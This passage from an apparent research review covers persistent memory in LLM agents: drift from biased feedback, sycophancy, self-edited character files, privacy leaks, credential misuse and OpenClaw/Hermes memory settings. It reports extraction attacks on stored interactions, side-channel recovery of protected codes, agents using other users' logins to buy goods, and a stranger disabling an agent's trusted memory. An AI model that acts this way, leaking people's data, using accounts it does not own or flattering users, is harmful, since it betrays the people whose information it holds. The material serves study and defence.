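The instruction recovered a little over a quarter of the lost refusals. It adds almost no overhead, so it seems worth including, but an agent protected by the instruction alone would still be much less safe than an agent with no memory.

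### Biased and accurate feedback

Two studies from 2026 help to show whether agents would still drift if the feedback were fair. One used biased feedback and the other used accurate feedback.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. A language model wrote the entries, and people checked them. The misleading ones were mostly accurate but left out a caveat or generalised too far, such as a note saying that coffee cured a headache. Each agent then handled three related requests in turn and stored its answers. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe but inconvenient answers.

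The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across the nine models. These averages were calculated from the individual results because some of the averages in the paper's text don't match its table.

| Task and feedback | First request | Third request |
|---|---|---|
| 108 advice questions, no feedback | 76.2% | 75.2% |
| 108 advice questions, biased feedback | 76.2% | 85.5% |
| 83 tasks with tools, no feedback | 75.6% | 84.3% |
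| 83 tasks with tools, biased feedback | 74.5% | 90.1% |

By the third request, biased feedback had added about ten percentage points on advice questions and six on tasks with tools. The increase was largest for some of the stronger models. On advice questions, GPT-5 ended at 59% without feedback and 78% with it.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the failures come from memory, not from gaps in the models' knowledge. Their control supports this only for advice questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of first requests without memory and 67% with it. Two Qwen models showed similar gaps. On tasks with tools, memory made almost no difference to the two models they tested. Qwen3-32B's failure rate rose from 78.3% to 89.2% over the three requests without memory, and from 77.1% to 89.2% with it, probably because the later requests were harder.

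*TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removed both the misleading entries and the bias. Its agents began with an empty memory, worked through ordinary problems in science, maths, code and tool use, and wrote their own entries. After each problem they learned only whether the final answer was right, and this feedback was always accurate. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agents on separate questions about safety, privacy, truthfulness and similar qualities. The table shows the share of these questions that agents using ReasoningBank, an existing memory method, handled acceptably.

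| Subject | Qwen3-32B, empty memory | Qwen3-32B, after learning | GPT-5.2, empty memory | GPT-5.2, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 80.2% | 79.9% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Maths | 55.0% | 50.7% | 69.0% | 67.3% |
| Code | 46.2% | 39.5% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Tool use | 77.5% | 76.2% | 75.8% | 58.1% |

All eight scores fell, but five fell by less than two points, which may be noise. Another memory method raised the science scores of both models by more than six points. Drift can therefore happen even when feedback is accurate, but it was mostly small and sometimes beneficial. The benefits could also be large, as when ReasoningBank raised Qwen's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 35% to 78%.

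The exception is GPT-5.2, which dropped almost 18 points on tool use. It also completed fewer of the tasks there with ReasoningBank's memory (44.8%) than without it (48.6%). This is a single result, but it is probably the most relevant one in the table for a public agent that can issue refunds or change accounts.

### Summaries that lose their qualifications

An agent can be misled by a true statement in its memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes an office assistant that had processed two emails about severance pay, one granting an employee £15,000 and the other granting a colleague £25,000. The assistant's memory condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. No email supported that figure, and the employer may have had no plan to pay it.

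In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish semantic drift, in which repeated summarising gradually distorts facts, from procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but a simple calculation shows why repetition matters. If each summary independently has a 90% chance of keeping a particular qualification, the qualification has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten summaries.

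The most important qualification to a statement is often the situation in which someone made it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent applies a user's personal habit to professional work. In one scenario, an agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a quick validation check, although the job needs a comprehensive one.

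They wrote 105 such scenarios with the help of a language model and ran each with no memory, with neutral memories and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. For each run they took the settings that mattered to the task and calculated the share r that moved to a worse value than without memory. Tool drift is the difference between the two memory conditions:

Δ = r(trait memories) − r(neutral memories)

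Subtracting the result for neutral memories removes the effect of merely having something in memory. The coding experiment by Shao and colleagues lacked this control. Across eight models, r was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with trait memories. The difference, Δ, ranged from 0.33 to 0.78.

These results are worst cases because the researchers revised each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, and the memories often shared words with the tool's settings. When they moved the memories to other scenarios with no words in common, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift, while GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. The problem extends beyond invented tools to publicly listed ones. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 listed tools as vulnerable, and the researchers produced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools.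 In one test on a copied tool definition, the agent set a confidential code project to public.

The drift persisted when three common memory frameworks selected what to store from simulated conversations. They often dropped the personal context and saved the preference as a general instruction, so the model had no way to identify it as irrelevant. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced r from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral value of 0.07.

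Dabas and colleagues gave each agent one user, so they did not test what happens when users share a memory store. In a shared store, a preference that had lost its context might also no longer be linked to the user who expressed it, and one customer's impatience could shape how the agent handles everyone's orders. This would resemble the case where one user's definition of "last year" made a later user's count wrong.

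### Remembered views and flattery

Memory can also make an agent too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. The best evidence comes from real users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without what the chatbot had learned about each student. Another model judged whether the advice attributed any fault to the user.

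A short memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became 25% more agreeable when it had the user's full conversations. Some of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the user, because Llama also became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, when given made-up conversations instead of the user's own.

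The students rated how closely two models' political explanations reflected their own views. The explanations leaned towards a student's views only when the model could infer them.

Storing facts about a user may make an agent more sycophantic than keeping the conversation does. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared the two across three memory systems and five models, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from extraction, the step that turns a conversation into stored facts. A likely reason is that a passing opinion looks firmer once the agent has stored it as a fact about the user, which would make this another case of a lost qualification.

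Claims of expertise are a particular problem for public agents because anyone can make them and the agent usually can't verify them. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases in which a memory describes the user as an expert and the model then defers to that user's mistaken opinion. Separate memory stores for each user would keep this deference from affecting other users, but the agent would still agree with each user a little too readily.

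### Agents that edit their own description

Some agents can rewrite the file that describes their character and values, as the OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* could. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this with 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a simulated desert, where an agent that ran out of water died. The agents' original characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a fixed description of its original character and a copy that it could revise once it had stored enough memories it considered important.

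Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their descriptions. The largest group, with 27, concerned self-deception. One example was a resolution not to excuse inaction by calling it strategy. In one run, the ruthless characters gained nine boundaries overall, but by a stricter count only one of these protected anyone else.

In a second set of runs, the researchers varied how much important material an agent had to store before it could reflect. Agents changed their descriptions of themselves more often when this threshold was lower. Five of 25 agents did so at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. Eight revisions in 75 agent histories are too few to tell whether the threshold affects the direction of change.

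The results don't suggest that the agents became more harmful. But the study measured what the agents wrote about themselves, not whether they acted on it, and many died before they could revise their descriptions. The prompt also showed each agent its old and new descriptions side by side, which may have encouraged it to look for signs of growth.

### From simulated ratings to public approval

The experiments differ in who wrote the memories and whether real people took part.

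| Experiment | Who wrote the memories | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | The agent | None |
| Shao and colleagues, 40 cases | The researchers | Invented, with invented ratings |
| Shao and colleagues, 100 rounds | The agent | Simulated |
| Xie and colleagues | A language model, with the agent's answers added | Simulated |
| Cheng and colleagues | The agent | None |
| Dabas and colleagues | A language model, or memory frameworks | Invented or simulated |
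| Ng and colleagues | The agents | None |
| Xiong and colleagues | The agent, after a starting set | None |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent | None |
| Jain and colleagues | Profiles drawn from real conversations | 38 students |

The evidence that agents copy their own errors, and that ordinary work can weaken their refusals, comes from memories the agents wrote themselves. Most of the evidence that agents put approval ahead of what users need comes from memories written by hand or by a model. The rest comes from one simulated service agent, and none of the ratings came from real customers.

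Likes and replies could mislead a public agent in the same way if it stores them with a record of what it did and consults them later. It would then have everything the simulated service agent had. Likes may even be a worse guide than customer ratings, because they come mainly from onlookers. A sarcastic answer to a confused customer might get hundreds of likes without helping the customer.

A public agent also has many more chances to learn the wrong lesson, just as it faces more attempted attacks. If in one conversation in 1,000 (an invented figure) the agent did something it shouldn't and was praised for it, a test of 100 conversations would probably miss the problem, but 5,000 conversations would almost certainly include it. One case won't always be enough to change the agent's behaviour, because its memory also holds other entries on the same subject, but in the simulation a single refund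 outweighed at least 50 rounds of earlier experience.

The main contrary evidence comes from a study of Moltbook, where upvotes didn't visibly shift agents towards the subjects of their popular posts. But the study covered only the subjects of posts, and it didn't establish whether the agents stored their upvotes.

The findings from simulated ratings could plausibly apply to public approval, but this has not been tested. An operator with a running agent could test it fairly easily by copying the agent's memory, deleting the likes and ratings from one copy, and giving the agent the same requests with each copy.

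## Measurements of what stored interactions reveal

An agent's stored interactions can harm the people who supplied them, even if its behaviour never drifts and nobody poisons its memory. For example, a customer may mention their surgery while rescheduling a delivery, and the agent may reveal it to someone else months later.

### Contextual integrity

Most researchers who measure this harm rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than on whether it stays secret. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI memory. In its example, a user tells an assistant about a medical problem to get health advice, and the assistant later uses that information in an email to the user's colleague.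 The user shared the information willingly, and may even have switched the memory feature on, but the norms of asking for health advice don't allow the assistant to pass it on to colleagues.

Whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. For example, a patient expects a doctor to keep what they say confidential. Changing any one of these five factors can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

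The theory therefore doesn't simply divide information into public and private, as *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out. This matters a great deal for public agents, because that division would let them reuse anything in a public thread. Suppose a customer replies publicly to a shop's agent that she needs her parcel held because she'll be in hospital on Tuesday. Anyone can read this, but she wrote it to rearrange a delivery, and the post will soon drop out of view. If the agent stores the remark and repeats it a year later when her employer asks about an order, the recipient, the purpose and the terms of sharing have all changed. The agent has also found the old post, connected it to her and revealed it at a damaging moment, which few strangers would have bothered to do.

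### Recall in the wrong setting

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models share remembered facts only in settings where they are appropriate. It used ten fictional people, each with roughly 147 facts about their health, money, legal trouble, relationships and similar matters. A model wrote messages on each person's behalf for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or negotiating a lease. Every fact was in the model's context, so the experiment measured only how the model used the facts and not whether it could retrieve them.

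GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate to share for each task, answering in turn as people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. The researchers counted only labels that were the same in all three roles, so the violations should be fairly clear. The average task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

The violation rate covers every fact that a model should withhold in at least one task. It is the share of these facts that the model revealed, in any of n attempts, in a task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that the model included. The table gives both for n = 5.

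| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o revealed the fewest inappropriate facts, but it also left out more than half of what recipients needed. Among the other models, the number of inappropriate facts a model revealed had little to do with the number of necessary facts it included. For example, Qwen-3 32B included about as many necessary facts as GPT-5 but revealed almost three times as many inappropriate ones.

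The violation rate is a running total, so it grows with use. With GPT-5, it was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% when the model attempted every task five times. A rate of 9.6% means the model revealed about 14 facts per person over 40 messages, or roughly one new fact every three messages.

Models often picked the right subject but shared too much detail about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of the financial facts it didn't need. In other messages, models told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and gave a benefits office the case number of a divorce.

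In another test relevant to retention settings, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its completeness stayed the same. Storing fewer irrelevant facts would therefore not have reduced completeness on these tasks, although an operator can't always know in advance which facts will be irrelevant.

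Stricter privacy instructions reduced GPT-5's violations but also its completeness. Training may work better than instructions. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model trained to judge what is appropriate in each setting revealed less than 5% of protected facts after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training.

### What commercial assistants keep and pass on

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what five commercial assistants stored from chats, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues supplied the memories ready-made. Jarin and colleagues invented two people with 83 personal attributes each and had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. In the basic version, neither person asked an assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history, left persistent memory in place and checked what information each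 assistant still had.

ChatGPT had kept 81% of the attributes. Claude had kept the fewest, 31%, but that included all the financial ones. Asking about each attribute separately revealed an average of 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page that users can inspect. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the attributes on that page, so a user who checked it could easily conclude that the assistant had stored nothing.

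In another version, the invented people pasted in text containing words such as "remember" and asked for help with it. The share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%. Copilot apparently treated the pasted words as an instruction to store information, although the invented people had given no such instruction.

The researchers also prompted Gemini, a product anyone can use, to send emails to an outside recipient. It included the target stored fact in 31.9% of tests, and 59 of the 83 attributes reached the recipient at least once, including a miscarriage and a person's immigration status. The prompts were meant to draw these facts out, so the 31.9% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary emails would reveal them.

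### Disclosure through a shared store

When many people use one agent, it may reveal one user's information to another. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares a system of agents. Scheduling a meeting, for example, requires the information that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment.

Each fact has one label for whether the task calls for it and another for who may know it. An appropriateness violation occurs when an agent shares a fact that the task doesn't call for. A visibility violation occurs when any fact, even a useful one, reaches someone who shouldn't have it or a store that person's agent can read.

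The researchers tested memory in a system where each person had one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had either no memory or both a private store of their own and access to one shared store. The ranges below cover three levels of privacy instruction, and the middle row is for the strictest level.

| Measure | No memory | Private and shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary facts collected | – | 14.2–24.9 points more |
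| Inappropriate facts in messages between agents | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Facts exposed to the wrong user | 14.9–28.0% | 35.6–50.0% |

The first two rows show that agents with memory were better at collecting what the task needed and passed fewer inappropriate facts to one another. They also sent fewer messages, because they could read the store instead of asking. An operator who audited only the messages would have recorded an improvement in privacy, but Gupta and colleagues conclude that the leakage had moved into the store, where total exposure was much higher.

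The stores lasted for a single task, so the experiment provides little evidence about what builds up over months. It provides more about which facts agents reveal. In one test, a single agent that knew everything revealed facts plainly unrelated to the task 0.2% of the time, private details attached to a useful fact 36% of the time, and facts that looked relevant but weren't 43% of the time. A write policy that stores "busy from 10 to 11" without the reason would remove the attached detail, if the agent can tell the useful fact from the private detail when it writes.

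Separating entries by user doesn't fully solve the problem, because one person can belong to several audiences. Bob may tell an agent something in a private chat that he wouldn't say in a group, and a store that labels both remarks "Bob" can't distinguish them. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) proposes labelling each entry with the people who were present when the agent recorded it. If A is that audience and V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, the agent may recall the entry only if

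V ⊆ A

that is, only if everyone now present was also present then. Something Bob said in a group can come up in his private chat, but nothing from his private chat can come up in the group. If the system can't tell who is watching, it assumes that everyone is and recalls only public entries.

No forbidden entry reached the agent's context in any of 79 invented scenarios. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule itself. The comparison systems leaked by definition, so the test doesn't estimate how often an ordinary agent leaks information from one audience to another.

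Anyone may read a public reply, so V is everyone, and the rule never lets the agent use what it learned in private messages there. But the agent may repeat a remark from a public thread anywhere, because the remark's audience is already everyone. The rule would therefore allow it to repeat the customer's remark about her hospital stay. Contextual integrity also depends on why she made the remark, which a list of those present doesn't record.

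A shared memory store can leak little private information. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, built a memory system that decides whether each lesson is available to one user, one agent, one user-agent pair, or everyone. It handles private material separately and never writes it to a store that other users can read. To test the system, the researchers made up private facts about invented users and planted them in files near the agents' programming and office tasks. At most 0.02% of checks found a planted fact where another user could read it, and task success rose by up to 16 percentage points compared with no memory.

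The agents opened the planted files in no more than 26% of attempts, so many of the facts probably never reached the memory system. Users' document preferences, which the agents needed for their work, appeared in another user's memory in 0.9–4.8% of checks. The higher figure may better indicate the risk for a public agent, because its users tell it about themselves directly.

### Using another person's account

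A shared store may also contain passwords. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies what happens when an agent serving one person recalls another person's login. The login is genuine and no attacker is involved, but the agent may use it for the wrong person.

One study used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can enter and change. The study separately measured how often an agent recalled another person's login, how often it used that login, and how often it changed that person's account.

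When one memory store held 763 past logins and agents recalled five entries per task, they recalled someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps they needed. They rarely used those logins, so measuring only recall would have greatly overestimated the harm. DeepSeek Flash used someone else's login in 0 of 60 tasks with one wording of the entries and 3 of 60 with another, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0 of 30.

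To provoke the mistake, the researchers then replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's and presented it as the user's record. Each of the seven models now used that login in at least 28 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. When the user's own login was also present, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet.

The wording of the entry also made a large difference. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which each model used the other person's login. The last two columns differ only in whether each note names the login's owner.

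| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner tag at the end | Note, no owner | Note naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

Across two sets of tasks, naming the owner in the note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. This also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, so the models weren't just matching a name to a similar username. A general instruction to use only the current user's logins helped much less. It reduced misuse of unlabelled records from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

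The ownership label has to be correct, though. When every note named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet did so in 19 of 35. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend identifying the owner from an authenticated session and also keeping access controls. The impersonation of Ash's owner on Discord showed that a display name is not enough to identify the owner.

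Task success was a poor indicator of safety here. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one of them, DeepSeek bought earbuds with that person's saved card.

The labels slightly reduced task completion. When memory held only the user's own logins, agents with owner-labelled notes completed three to five fewer tasks per model. The researchers settled on their main hypothesis after collecting most of the data, but they had fixed the second set of tasks and the wordings beforehand, and the effect is far too large to be due to chance. The test doesn't measure how often the mistake would happen in practice, because they designed it to provoke the mistake and ran it in one simulated environment.

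Agents have passed logins to one another outside this simulation. KC and colleagues describe an internal OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which agents left notes in a shared file store. Agents working on other tasks found the notes, and exposed login details spread between tasks through the store, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

### Secrets that no single session contains

An agent can also reveal something that nobody told it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory entry shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, these facts show that the user has counselling there on that date, and the agent may say so while writing a packing list.

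MemJoin is a set of 288 invented cases of this kind. For each case, three models checked that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two of them had to be able to infer it from the full history. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order and retrieved up to five entries for a later task that didn't require the secret. Qwen3.5-9B wrote the answers and was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need.

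A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret (the person, service, place and date). The table also shows how often the service, place and date were all among the recalled entries, and the results when the model received the entire store.

| What the model received | Details recalled | Secret disclosed | Secret disclosed, entire store |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
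| LangMem | 60.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| Full transcript of every session | 100% | 22.9% | – |

All six systems disclosed fewer secrets than the full transcript did. Some had lost or failed to recall part of the secret, but A-Mem and MemGPT recalled every detail and still disclosed only about half as many as the transcript. Yang and colleagues suspected that the links between entries mattered as well as their contents. They replaced the names and identifiers that connected entries, then looked at 207 cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% for A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% for MemGPT.

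Memory occasionally made matters worse. A-Mem disclosed 15 secrets that the full transcript did not, perhaps because it had brought scattered details closer together.

A write policy that checks each new entry for sensitive content wouldn't help much here, because each entry is harmless by itself. Recalling only one entry per task eliminated disclosure for A-Mem and MemGPT, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20% to 13% for A-Mem and from 18% to 16% for MemGPT.

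These rates come from a small model that completed few of the tasks under any condition. Six other models also disclosed secrets with every memory system, and rates across all the models ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. None of the models had more than 31 billion parameters, and many agents now use larger ones.

MemJoin may also miss cases in which the recipient combines the details. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor whose country lets former patients leave the diagnosis off insurance forms. A chatbot with memory helps fill in the form without mentioning cancer, but it does mention regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. A public agent could easily reveal similar details in separate replies, and anyone could collect them.

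### Extraction and membership tests

An attacker can also try to get other people's stored interactions by asking the agent for them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured how much an attacker could extract from two GPT-4o agents, one for health records and one for online shopping. Each agent had 200 past requests in memory and retrieved the few most similar ones as examples for each new request. Like an ordinary user, the attacker could only send messages and see the results.

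With thirty messages, the attacker extracted 50 different stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The agents had retrieved 55 and 27 different requests in total, so they revealed nearly everything they retrieved. Retrieval limited the attack because the attacker could only get entries that the search brought into the context.

A larger store exposed more requests in total but a smaller share of them. The health agent revealed 31 requests when it had 50 in memory and 59 when it had 500. The search method mattered more. The health agent matched requests by counting differences in characters. With 200 requests stored, switching it to a search by meaning reduced the number recovered from 50 to between 20 and 27. The reverse change to the shopping agent raised its number from 26 to 46.

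GPT-4o is now an old model, and neither agent had any protection against this attack, so current agents may resist it better. But the attacker needed no special access, so any user of a public agent with a shared store could try the same attack.

A membership test checks only whether a given record is in the store, but that can reveal private information. For example, if a clinic's public agent has an entry about someone, that person has probably contacted the clinic. Liu's system guards against such tests by giving the same "not found" reply whether an entry is missing or off limits.

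In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) came close to a membership test. They tried to learn whether an agent's memory contained a certain kind of fact, such as a health condition, from messages that never mentioned it. A fact in the context can slightly change the wording, length or format of a reply even when the model keeps it to itself. The researchers trained a small model to detect such changes in the output of Claude Opus 4.6, using the invented people from CIMemories and 15 kinds of fact. They measured success as

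advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

which is zero for pure guessing. The trained model scored 0.638 − 0.319 = 0.319. A language model that simply read the messages for signs of the fact scored 0.082 − 0.024 = 0.058.

An advantage of 0.319 is well above chance but is weak evidence about any one person. If 5% of users had a condition, only about one in ten of the people flagged would have it. Short numbers are easier to recover. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every direct request for a four-digit code it had been told to protect, yet a trained decoder worked out 82% of such codes from its replies to unrelated requests. Replies from two other models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, revealed nothing measurable about codes of that length.

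A filter that searches replies for private facts can't catch this kind of leak. Keeping the entry out of the context prevents it, which is a good reason to decide who may see an entry before the agent recalls it.

### Invented users and real ones

The people in these experiments are invented or come from research datasets. Jarin and colleagues tested real products, but with invented people. They cite earlier research on ChatGPT, in which users had not asked for 96% of the stored memory entries and 28% of the entries contained personal information. That research covers a private assistant, and people probably tell a shop's public account less about themselves.

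The results could depend heavily on how much is stored about each person. The ten people in CIMemories have about 147 facts each, built around events such as infidelity or a promotion, while a shop's agent may store only a customer's delivery preference and one complaint. Violations rose as inappropriate facts accumulated, so the shop's agent might reveal far less about each person, though it would hold records on many more people.

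It is also unclear which information flows real people would object to. Language models supplied the labels for CIMemories. Human annotators agreed with about 87% of the appropriateness labels and 81% of the visibility labels in PiSAs, but they were judging workplace scenarios. Wang, Unal and colleagues took their privacy labels from individual survey responses, and respondents could disagree about what was private. In these experiments, researchers did not ask people who had posted in public whether they would object to an agent bringing up their posts later.

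An operator could sample its agent's replies, pick out the stored facts about identifiable people, and ask those people whether they minded the agent using the facts in that context. Their answers would show how often the agent breaks people's expectations and which kinds of public remarks are better not stored.

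## Settings that limit what an agent keeps

An operator can intervene at several points, from the decision to store a memory entry to its deletion. OpenClaw and Hermes, the two agents that Dash and colleagues compared, have many of the same controls but different defaults. The table shows the defaults in early December 2026.

| Choice | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on or off | On, with a separate switch for each automatic way of saving | On, with a switch for each of two memory files |
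| Who can cause a write | Anyone, but strangers' content can't be promoted to core memory | Anyone who talks to the agent, subject to a scan for hostile patterns |
| Human approval before storing | None for automatic saving | Available, but off |
| Core instructions | For people to write, in ordinary files | In ordinary files |
| Scope | One session for all private messages, one for each group | One store for everyone who uses a profile |
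| Expiry | None for memory files | None, but a size limit |
| How the agent reads memory | Loads core files and searches the rest | Loads memory files and searches past conversations |
| Inspection and rollback | Editable text, with earlier versions saved | Editable text, with deleted procedures restorable |
| Deletion | By session, participant or source | By entry |

### Turning memory off

Hermes has one memory file for the agent's own notes and another for a profile of its user. Turning both off removes the agent's tool for writing to them. According to Nous Research, an external memory service keeps working unless the operator disables it separately.

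With both files off, Hermes still keeps every conversation in a database that the agent can search. On platforms such as Telegram and Discord, a chat remains one session until somebody starts a new one, even if the machine restarts. A public agent could therefore still have weeks of strangers' messages in its context, at least in summarised form.

An operator can turn off OpenClaw's reminder to save important context before compaction. A separate setting turns off "dreaming", which OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes as a background job that moves selected notes into long-term memory, by default at 3 a.m. every day. With both off, the agent can still write to its memory files during ordinary work unless the operator restricts its file and shell tools.

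OpenClaw also has an incognito mode that keeps a conversation off the disk and deletes it after 24 hours, or sooner if the server restarts. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, the agent can still save information to a file during an incognito conversation, and these conversations can start only from OpenClaw's own control screen. The mode is therefore little use for messages that arrive from a public platform.

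Operators should set these options explicitly, because an upgrade can change the defaults. Dreaming was off by default in an earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation. According to its release notes, OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* turned dreaming on by default, stopped resetting sessions automatically and, on personal installations, let an agent recall material from its other private conversations. An operator who had never changed these settings would have upgraded to an agent that kept and reused considerably more. The release probably came out in late August 2026 or later, because it included a deletion command that the project approved on 25 August.

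### Choosing which sources can write

OpenClaw labels each memory entry with one of four classes, which its *Memory architecture* defines as content from the owner, content the agent derived from the owner's content, untrusted content and system instructions. Untrusted content includes web pages and group chat messages from anyone other than the owner. The labels are stored in database fields that the model can't change by writing text, so pretending to be the owner in a message doesn't give that message the owner's label.

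The label matters most during dreaming, which can't promote untrusted entries to core memory, however often the agent recalls them. The entries can remain in the agent's daily notes, where it can search for them. When a tool returns material that it marks as coming from the network, OpenClaw also treats everything the agent writes before the user's next message as untrusted. This rule depends on the tool marking the material, so reading a stranger's text from a local file, for example, doesn't trigger it.

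Nearly everyone is a stranger to a public agent, so this rule would keep most of what the public says out of core memory. It would also keep out useful corrections, such as a customer's note that the shop's returns page is out of date, and the owner would have to add those by hand.

The rule may also give strangers a way to disable the agent's main memory. OpenClaw keeps one trust record for the whole main memory file. If the agent edits the file while answering someone other than its owner, the entire file becomes untrusted and OpenClaw stops loading it automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, later edits through the agent's normal tools don't restore trust. Under these rules, a stranger who persuaded the agent to add one harmless line could stop everything the owner had put there from loading automatically. The problem appears in the server log and in the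 output of a diagnostic command, but the operator has to check them. Denying the agent write access in public conversations would prevent this attack.

An operator can also exclude whole sessions from dreaming by channel, type of chat or external source, such as Gmail. OpenClaw excludes nothing by default. An exclusion applies only to future dreaming and to imports of old sessions. It doesn't remove existing entries, keep the excluded sessions out of the search index or prevent the agent from editing a memory file directly.

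Hermes relies more on the content of each entry. It blocks entries that contain invisible characters or match known patterns of injection or credential theft. This should stop some crude attacks, but it may miss a false claim about where to send refund requests, which need not contain any of these.

### Human approval and fixed instructions

Hermes can require a person's approval before it saves new memories, but this setting is off by default. In the command-line interface, it asks for approval immediately. On messaging platforms, it queues proposed entries, along with any from the background review that runs after some conversations. An operator can review the queue from a messaging platform, so it is important to check that strangers can't send approval commands to a public agent.

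Procedures have a separate approval setting, also off by default. If an operator turns on approval only for memory entries, the agent can still write procedures without approval. Dash and colleagues considered procedures the more damaging target.

OpenClaw has no queue like Hermes's for dreaming. It filters entries by fixed rules, has a model merge those that pass, and writes a summary for people to read afterwards. An operator who wants to approve promotions first can turn dreaming off, preview the candidates with a command, and then apply them by hand. Like Hermes's queue, this only works if somebody has time to read the entries. On a busy public account, reviewers may end up approving entries in bulk.

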